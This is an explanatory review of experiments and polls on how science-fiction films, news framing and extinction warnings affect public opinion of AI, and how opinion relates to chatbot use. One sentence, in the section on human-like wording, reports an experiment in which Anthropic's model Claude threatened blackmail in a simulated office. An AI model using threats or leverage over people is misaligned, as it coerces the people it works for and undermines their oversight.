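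Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what care robots might do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and still 0.97 two weeks later. But the film had no detectable effect on whether they would use or buy such a robot. The differences of 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 points two weeks later were well within what chance would produce.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect of the film on willingness to use a robot. Students with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying these steps together gave a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.30 points. But the researchers randomised only the films, so the links between clarity, principles and willingness are correlations among answers that students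 gave in the same sitting. A student who likes robots will probably say that robots fit their principles and that they would use one, whatever film they have seen.

The paper's abstract mentions the indirect path but not the lack of an overall effect, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the film made people want robots. In the paper, Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also put some people off, which would cancel out the benefit. They also say their sample may have been too small. To detect a *d* of 0.33 four times out of five, an experiment with two groups needs about 290 people, roughly five times as many as they had.

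The experiment also gives little support to the theory of absorption. The two films absorbed their audiences equally, and the robot film did not affect the most absorbed students differently from the rest. Some earlier experiments found that the persuasive effect of stories grew over time, but this one found no sign of that. With only 56 students, though, the experiment is weak evidence against the theory.

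### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood's monsters to frighten the public. In a 2018 study, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the public reacts this way. They summarised the study on the politics site Good Authority.

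Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and tested whether calling them "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked which popular science-fiction films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample got this question before the weapons questions, as a reminder of the films, and the other half got it afterwards.

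Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that people supported a ban equally whether its backers were called the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. With 500 people in each half, the 2018 experiment could reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.18, so the reminder probably had at most a small effect on the average American. When the researchers asked people to explain their views, most gave moral or military reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

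People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition among the most devoted viewers. The general difference between fans and others is a correlation, because Young and Carpenter did not randomly assign people to be fans. They did assign the reminder at random, so its effect on fans is better evidence that memories of films can influence an opinion. But that effect comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance.

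A list of film titles also exposes people to very little fiction. The experiment shows that campaigners gain little by adding a frightening label to weapons that people already dislike, but it can't show what Americans would think if *The Terminator* had never existed.

Pictures from films may matter more when the accompanying text has the same tone. In an experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues (2021), some people saw pictures of menacing AI from films, such as Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*, while others saw friendly helper robots. They also read text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger out of control. Support for AI was highest among those who got friendly pictures with hopeful text and lowest among those who got menacing pictures with alarming text.

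### An audience for a book on extinction

In their non-fiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably wipe out humanity. Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026 and then discussed objections with a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority.

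These figures are weak evidence of the book's effect on its readers. People who attend a talk about human extinction are likely to be worried already, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some may also have given a higher number out of politeness or because the arguments were fresh in their minds. A randomised test would give some people this book and others a different one, then ask both groups again months later.

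### Surveys of viewers

Most studies of films and robots are surveys that compare people who have seen many robot films with people who have seen few. In these surveys, frequent viewers usually like robots more.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and measured their attitudes with a short form of the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitude. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL·E*, were each weakly associated with less negative attitudes. None of the films with menacing robots was significantly associated with attitudes. Almost half of the respondents were at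 a London event where people dress up and explore film sets before a surprise screening of *Blade Runner*, so the sample was not typical of the public.

Older people show a similar pattern. S. Shyam Sundar, Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung at Penn State asked 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with robots. The university's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* (2016) reported that those who remembered more films were less anxious about robots, even when the robots they remembered were threatening. People who felt sympathy for a film robot were also more positive about real ones. But people who remember more films may simply have better memories, and so may have less reason to worry about learning to operate a robot.

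Banks repeated part of this study with 410 American adults of all ages. Participants explained in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, named all the robot characters they could remember, then watched a video of a real robot and rated it. The characters they remembered had little to do with how they described robots, which fits poorly with cultivation theory. But people who sympathised with film robots tended to judge the real robot more favourably as a social being. Perhaps films teach people little about what robots are but get them used to sympathising with robots, and they then respond to real ones the same way. It is equally possible that some people sympathise easily with any machine that has a face.

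In a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, reported in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) found that people who considered films and series accurate about AI were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a tool of surveillance. Films may have given them these ideas, but people who already believe that AI will rise up may also be more likely to find films like *The Terminator* realistic.

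A survey that questions the same people twice can at least show whether viewing comes before a change of opinion. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, questioned a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in the autumn. How often people watched science fiction did not predict whether they became more or less supportive of AI. Each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and the data are precise enough to rule out a change much larger than 0.08. If films shape opinion over decades, however, most of their effect on an adult would have happened before the first interview.

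Brewer and colleagues did find that people who watched more science fiction tended to support AI more if they also followed technology news, and less if they often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues. The researchers suggest that the news, which was mostly positive, helped people interpret the films favourably, while conversations may have brought out the frightening examples. Taking these combinations of habits into account explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in attitude, so they have little practical importance.

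### Why viewers often like robots

The simplest explanation for the survey results is that people choose what they watch. Someone who enjoys technology is more likely both to watch *Star Wars* and to welcome a robot, a possibility Riek and colleagues acknowledge. Brewer and colleagues' first interviews support this explanation. After they accounted for education, income, trust in scientists, reliance on technology and other differences, science-fiction viewing was not significantly related to support for AI.

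Familiarity may also play a part. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if nothing good happens, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. That would explain why menacing robots in films don't seem to worsen people's opinions of robots. Films also show what a technology could be used for, which may excite people even when the plot ends badly.

In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 Americans from an opt-in online panel about two technologies that don't exist: copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. Fiction often makes mind copying look horrible, as in the television series *Black Mirror*, where people imprison and torture copied minds. Yet frequent science-fiction viewers were more supportive of both technologies, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, politics, income and total viewing. Viewers who became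 deeply absorbed in science fiction were also more likely to support making other planets habitable and to expect both technologies to arrive. The survey took place only once, so these links may arise because people who find the ideas exciting seek out stories about them.

Young and Carpenter found that fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, so fans do not simply like all technology. They may well want a robot that cooks dinner and still object to an armed one.

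### What people can imagine

Fiction may influence what people picture when they think of AI without much changing how they feel about it. In Brewer and colleagues' first interviews, in 2020, 11% of Americans mentioned a work of science fiction when asked what AI brought to mind, most often *The Terminator*. Those people were no more or less supportive of AI than the rest. The 29% who mentioned robots already looks dated, since Pew's respondents in 2026 named chatbots far more often. The wording of the two questions differed, but fiction probably has more competition now that most people have encountered AI themselves.

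Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

Students found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror* when describing bad futures, and about a third used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know what they meant. One answered "Like the Matrix!" When describing good futures, students hoped for better health care or safer streets but gave few details and mentioned few films. They did not usually treat films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the problems they showed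 could happen.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories. They worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it harder to argue for one. The interviews are good evidence that students who dislike science fiction still know its disasters, but weaker evidence that films caused the gap. A war against machines is easier to turn into a story than better hospitals are, and people might struggle just as much to describe a good future for cities or schools.

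## Does news coverage change what people think of AI?

In several randomised experiments, people who had just read an alarming article about AI gave more negative answers about it than people who had read nothing, and a hopeful article usually made answers more positive. The size of the change varied between experiments.

Many of these experiments test framing, which means stressing some aspects of a subject over others. One accurate article about a hospital's new diagnostic software could focus on the tumours it catches, and another on the patient records it stores. According to the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, people judge an issue by the considerations that come to mind most easily. A frame changes opinion by bringing one consideration to mind, provided the reader finds it relevant. Framing should therefore have the most effect on subjects that people have thought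 little about.

Two frames are especially common in news about new technology. The "social progress" frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve lives. The "Pandora's box" frame presents it as a danger that nobody can control once it is released.

Framing, in its pure form, changes only what a story emphasizes, but real articles also add facts. Someone who reads how much electricity AI consumes learns something new and also has their attention drawn to energy use. Experiments with full articles measure the combined effect, so they are poor tests of framing theory but better tests of how newspapers affect readers.

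### One sentence or a whole article

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of a very small amount of news, only one or two sentences. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 Americans from a probability sample a definition of AI. One group read nothing else. A second group also read a sentence saying that, in some people's view, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A third read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, and a fourth read both sentences. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers on a ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

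The average was 2.50 with no frame, 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one and 2.55 after both. Only the gap between the hopeful and alarming groups was statistically significant, and it was small (*d* = 0.17). Each sentence alone shifted the average by a *d* of only about 0.1 compared with no frame, which is too small to detect reliably with fewer than 500 people per group. Some later writers report these results as 58%, 59% and 55% of people supporting AI, percentages that point the same way but do not appear in the original article.

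The pictures in this experiment had no effect by themselves. There were sixteen combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each, and the highest and lowest of sixteen small groups will differ noticeably by chance alone. The gap between menacing pictures with the alarming sentence (2.22) and friendly ones with the hopeful sentence (2.70) may therefore be partly chance.

In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave about 3,000 Americans either a definition of AI or the same definition followed by a mock news article of just over 400 words, which is closer to real news than a single sentence would be. The positive article described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons tailored to each child. The negative article covered the same subjects and warned, for example, that pupils might never learn to write and would spend more time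 with devices than with teachers.

The effects were much larger than in 2020. On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and the positive article raised them by 0.40. If the standard deviation was about 1.5, these are *d*s of roughly 0.53 and 0.27. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. Palm and colleagues report the same two numbers for another question, whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error is more likely, so one of the pairs is doubtful.

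Only the negative article changed opinion on regulation. It raised the importance people gave to federal rules by 0.21 points. It also made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI, and reduced their trust in science to solve problems.

The articles may have had more effect than the sentences because they were longer, but also because they matched the questions more closely. Palm and colleagues' articles dealt with jobs, health care, safety and education, and the first questions afterwards covered the same topics, so someone who had just read about failing schools had an obvious answer ready. The 2020 sentences were about humanity in general, while the questions that followed them were about research and bans.

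Palm and colleagues also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The limit was generous, since most people need well over a minute to read 400 words. The control group had no article to read, so it lost nobody this way. It finished with 1,330 people, against 829 for the positive article and 877 for the negative one. If the groups began at equal size, the researchers dropped about a third of the people who got an article.

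The readers who remained were the patient ones, and they may have viewed AI differently from other people before they started. If they were 0.2 points more negative than average, the two articles would have had equal and opposite true effects of 0.60 points. The total gap of 1.20 points between the two article groups is more reliable than either group's distance from the control group, because both lost readers at a similar rate. The experiment is good evidence that articles change answers, but weaker evidence that bad news has twice the effect of good news.

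Some researchers also check whether readers noticed the tone. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people read positive or negative news articles about robots that work beside people in factories, and rated the two kinds of article very differently, especially in the feelings they aroused. This shows that at least some readers were paying attention, but people can easily recognise that an article is negative without becoming more negative about robots themselves.

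### Beliefs change more than policies

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans either a short text on AI's environmental effects or no text. Some texts were positive and described technology that saves energy, mainly in buildings. Others were negative and compared AI's energy use with that of whole countries. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist reporting on scientists' work. People answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer compared with no text.

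| Question | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (may be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Prefer an AI thermostat to an ordinary one | +11.2 | no clear change |
| Intend to use AI in future | no clear change | −9.3 |

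The negative text shifted the belief it addressed by 15% of the scale, close to the 13% shift from Palm and colleagues' negative article. It shifted support for regulation by only about 3% of the scale, also similar to Palm and colleagues' result. Both experiments used online panels in one country, but their texts, questions and research teams differed, so the agreement is some evidence that the results are reliable. One alarming article changes what Americans expect from AI much more than it changes what they want the government to do about it.

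Part of the reason may be that support for regulation was already high. People who had read nothing averaged about 42 on the question about regulating AI companies, where zero was neutral, which left less room for an increase. Someone who already wants these companies regulated because of privacy or jobs may not be swayed by another reason.

Answers to the subsidy question changed more, but both that question and much of the positive text were about heating and cooling systems. The negative text was about AI in general. Each text may simply have affected the questions closest to its subject, so it is risky to conclude that good and bad news affect different kinds of policy.

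The experiment also found effects beyond that subject. The negative text lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points. The positive text was mostly about buildings, yet it raised people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people put thermostats and chatbots in a single mental category, "AI". If they are right, a news story about one AI product can affect the reputation of all the others.

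Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. The one exception was the choice of a fridge, which is likely to be chance given so many comparisons. People who had read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, perhaps because until then they had not realised that the subject had two sides.

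The answers about thermostats, subscriptions and future use are all intentions, since nobody bought a thermostat or cancelled an account.

### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Journalists and companies often write that a chatbot "thinks", "wants" or "decides". Critics argue that this anthropomorphic language, which credits a machine with human abilities or feelings, makes people overestimate AI and so feeds both hype and needless fear. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the program perceives things.

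*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this criticism between January and May 2026. The researchers took published articles about two kinds of AI, the language models behind chatbots and the recommendation systems that suggest films or products, and made two versions of each with the same facts but different wording. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also changed who was described as acting, so that a program that "makes predictions" became one that companies use to make predictions.

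Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages and answered again. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815. They measured thirteen outcomes, including opinions on who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether AI is good for society.

Human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be under two hypotheses. For AI's effect on society, the results were about eight times as probable if the wording did not matter as if it had a modest effect. With the two kinds of AI combined, the evidence favoured no difference on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This is stronger evidence than merely failing to find an effect, although a very small effect is still possible.

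A fifth group of 97 people read warnings instead. Their packet contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers. It also described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude threatened blackmail in a simulated office. Part of the reason for including this group was that Palm and colleagues' results suggested warnings could change opinion in one sitting.

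Among people who read warnings about AI, the rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, but both ratings rose slightly in the other four groups, which read ordinary articles. The warnings therefore lowered each rating by about half a point relative to ordinary articles.

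The second comparison also changes one of the paper's conclusions, because it shows that people who read the warnings became more worried about losing control of AI relative to people who read ordinary articles. The warnings had seemed to have no clear effect on this fear because agreement with statements about it fell by 0.14. But the statements used after the reading were more extreme than those used before it, and agreement fell in every group, by between 0.29 and 0.75 among people who read ordinary articles.

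Wording had a modest effect on trust in a German experiment. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news-style article that presented AI as either progress or risk, in either human-like or machine-like terms. People trusted AI more after reading the progress article, and machine-like wording increased trust further. This is the opposite of what critics would expect, since they fear that human-like wording inflates confidence in AI. People in both experiments saw the wording only once, after years of reading that computers "think", so neither experiment can measure the effect of that earlier exposure.

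### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, weeks after AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it concluded, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 also feared distraction. One said that superintelligence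 is easy to tell stories about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

The critics assume that attention is limited, so people who worry about a machine uprising in 2040 will worry less about a biased hiring program today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

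Participants saw five headlines with opening paragraphs about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and false information, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across topics. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

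The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised ratings for present harms (by 0.18 of a point), perhaps because they made AI look worse in general. If the critics were right, those ratings should have fallen. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

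One result does fit the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who saw catastrophe headlines expected present harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance, the result fell just short of statistical significance. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new people, they found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within chance. On balance, the evidence is against distraction, at least for individual readers a few minutes after they see the headlines.

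In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But people answering a questionnaire can rate every danger eight out of ten, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research fund has a limited budget, so they have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To settle that, someone would have to count hearings, grants and news space on each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

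Critics say that talk of extinction makes AI look immensely powerful, which attracts investment and leaves present harms neglected. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. It also argues that more investment need not mean less attention to present harms, since companies have reason to worry about any harm that damages their brand.

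Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that extinction is too remote to move anyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least. They argue that this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have no experience to compare with an AI takeover. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. This gave them a reason to test the messages properly, but they also had a strategy to defend.

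A November 2025 article described AI as low on the public's list of problems. Polls from 2026 suggest this has changed somewhat, but a message about jobs may still persuade more people to sign a petition than one about extinction.

### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments measured opinion only once, right after participants finished reading. Studies of persuasion on other subjects suggest that much of the change in opinion would soon have disappeared.

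In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), American Democrats chatted for five minutes with an AI program about how Republicans think. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the effect had faded a week later, leaving a *d* of about 0.15. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. Human persuaders initially moved attitudes by 7.3 percentage points, and AI programs by 12.9. After a median of ten months, 0.4 points of the human effect and 1.9 points of the AI effect remained.

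If opinions of AI faded at these rates, Palm and colleagues' 0.80-point effect would shrink within a year to about 0.04 points at the faster rate and about 0.12 at the slower one. A news article can't answer a reader's objections as a conversation partner can, so its effect might fade even sooner. But people see the same stories about AI week after week, and repetition may renew an effect that wouldn't last after a single reading.

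In real life, people usually see repeated messages from both sides. A newspaper may carry a story about a new cancer test beside one about job losses, but most experiments give each person only one kind of message. Bingaman and colleagues showed some people both of their opposing sentences, and support was almost the same as without either. The sentences were too weak to prove that opposing messages cancel out, but the result suggests that one-sided experiments exaggerate the effect of mixed news coverage.

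The best evidence on news over a longer period comes from Brewer and colleagues, who surveyed the same Americans in March and autumn 2020. People who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI than those who rarely followed it, by 0.30 on a five-point scale (*d* of nearly 0.3). The news between the two interviews was mostly friendly. Of 114 stories about AI from leading newspapers and television networks, 55% used the social progress frame and 33% the Pandora's box frame. These results fit what Chong and Druckman call the "loudness hypothesis", the idea that people drift towards the frame they meet most often.

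Imprecise measurement could also explain these results. Brewer and colleagues compared people who had given similar answers in March, but three questions measure an attitude only roughly. Among people with the same score, those who follow technology news probably liked AI a little more than the score showed, so they would tend to score higher in the autumn even if they had read nothing in between. Other differences between the two kinds of reader, such as how many gadgets they try, could also have played a part. The survey makes a lasting effect of news more plausible, but it shows only a correlation.

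The public's views of AI also differed from the news coverage. When Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% gave a Pandora's box answer and 9% a social progress answer, whereas social progress was the more common of the two in the news. People who followed technology news were more likely to give either kind of answer and less likely to mention science fiction. Coverage may therefore give people arguments on both sides without determining which side they take.

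*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of 1,035 Americans, similarly found that people who followed technology news were more supportive of AI programs that make pictures. Because it questioned each person only once, it can't show whether the news or the support came first.

Major news events offer another test because many people hear about them at once. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked online searches for "AI regulation". Interest stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the international AI safety summit of 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Given the timing, the reports likely caused the searches. However, search services generally show interest relative to the busiest period, so "near zero" may still mean many thousands of searches. Searches also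 show curiosity rather than a change of opinion.

Annual polls are too infrequent to catch the effects of news stories on opinion of AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a system that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built the system and publishes the answers online. Researchers can use the daily figures to compare the weeks before and after a big story and see whether opinion returns to its earlier level. To attribute a change to that story, they would still need it to appear without other AI news, which seldom happens.

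## Do people who distrust AI use it less?

Quinnipiac University polls found that Americans used AI more in March 2026 than in April 2025, but their opinion of it had worsened.

| Share of American adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
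| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| Expect more good than harm | 38% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm or good | 18% | 11% |

Trust hardly changed over the year to March 2026, when 21% of respondents thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Much of the growth in pessimism seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four.

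Other pollsters also found that use was growing. Pew Research Center reported that the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though it changed the question in between. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years and 16% expected it to do good. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Pew's figure for daily use is 24%. AP-NORC's figure may be lower because its survey was mainly about where people get information.

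Some surveys, however, show opinion of AI improving. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found that positive views of AI's effect on society had grown into a majority by December 2025. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that views of AI were 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. One month's change may not last, but it is a reason not to assume that the decline in opinion is permanent.

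AI use does not always rise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys in which more than nine in ten respondents took part in both. Between February–March and June–July, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Summer holidays may explain some of this, although use also fell among people over 65. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%.

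### Usefulness, ease and fear

The best-known theory of why people start using software is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. The two beliefs that matter most in the model are perceived usefulness, which is how much someone thinks a program would improve their work, and perceived ease of use, which is how little effort they think it would take. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because a program that takes less effort leaves more time for other work. Both beliefs influence the intention to use the program, and intention leads to use.

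Davis tested the two beliefs on 152 people and four office programs. Among people who already had a program, ratings of its usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much they said they used it, compared with 0.45 for ratings of its ease of use. People put up with an awkward program if it did something they needed, but ease of use gave them little reason to open one that didn't.

The original model also included attitude, meaning how much someone liked the idea of using the program. Davis and two colleagues then followed 107 business students who had been offered a word processor, and found that attitude carried only part of the influence of the two beliefs. Students who thought the program would help them intended to use it even if they did not much like it. Later versions of the model left attitude out. The study also found that intentions predicted behaviour only loosely. Students' intentions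 after a one-hour introduction had a correlation of 0.35 with their use fourteen weeks later, which accounted for about 12% of the differences in use between students.

The model is about a particular program, while polls measure opinions of AI in general. A general fear can still reduce use if it changes what people believe about the program. Someone who has read that chatbots invent facts will expect less help from one, and someone who is nervous about computers will expect it to be harder to use. But people who fear that AI will destroy jobs or escape human control have no reason to expect a chatbot to be worse at drafting a letter, and one person's refusal to use it would not save any jobs. So people can fear what AI will do to the country and still use it every day.

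People judge AI's effects on themselves more favourably than its effects on society. In Pew's survey, 31% expected AI to harm them personally, while 40% expected it to harm society. Thirty per cent of all adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said that they hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users find that they help. Quinnipiac found a similar gap on jobs, with 70% of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs and 30% of employed people worried that it might make their own job obsolete.

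These results fit the model but are a weak test of it. People who use a chatbot every day have a reason to tell a pollster that it is useful, because that justifies the time they spend on it.

### Users and non-users

People who use AI more have a better opinion of it. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 classed respondents as light users if they had used AI between once and a few times in the past month, and as heavy users if they had used it many times or almost every day.

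| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect a negative effect on the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a positive effect on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Expect a negative effect on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Even heavy users were split equally on AI's effect on the country. The three groups differed a lot on education, where users can see the benefits directly, but not at all on privacy.

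The reasons people give for not using chatbots are hard to interpret because many users have the same worries. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew researchers asked non-users about five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% worry about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers, 29% not knowing how to use a chatbot, and 3% fear of what others would think. But worry about privacy is just as common among people who use AI constantly. Distrust is also widespread among users, since most Americans have used AI and Quinnipiac found that 76% of Americans trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. These worries may be sincere, and may still deter someone who sees little use in a chatbot, but they don't by themselves distinguish non-users from users. Lack of interest, the most common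 reason, is also the one that best fits the technology acceptance model.

Distrust may become more common among non-users as their number shrinks. The University of South Carolina survey found that the share citing lack of trust as a reason for not using AI doubled in a year, making it the fastest-growing barrier. The number of Americans avoiding AI out of distrust may not have grown, because curious people who hadn't got round to trying a chatbot have started using one, and the remaining non-users are more likely to have an objection. Two-thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it very likely.

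The link between use and opinion could arise because people who dislike AI avoid it, or because people who use it come to like it. A person's job could also explain both, since an office worker has more to gain from a chatbot than a bricklayer and may hear more praise of it from colleagues. The University of South Carolina found that people in creative and knowledge-based work were 16 or 17 points more likely than average to use AI for work or study, and were more optimistic about it.

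Repeated interviews with the same people could help to separate these explanations. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 47% to 40% among light users, while hardly changing overall. Sceptical light users becoming non-users would produce this pattern, but both changes are small enough to be chance. A proper test would compare each person's opinion in spring with their use in summer, which the published totals don't allow.

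### Women, men, young and old

In Pew Research Center's (2026) breakdown, the groups with the worst opinion of AI are often not the ones that use it least, which suggests that opinion does not strongly influence use.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 43% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% | 39% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% | 38% |
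| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% |

Young adults are the most pessimistic age group about AI but use it the most. Older people are less negative partly because more of them are unsure. Age evidently affects use through school, work and habits with technology, and these outweigh any effect of opinion. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at nearly the same rate (49% and 50%), even though Democrats are now more worried about AI.

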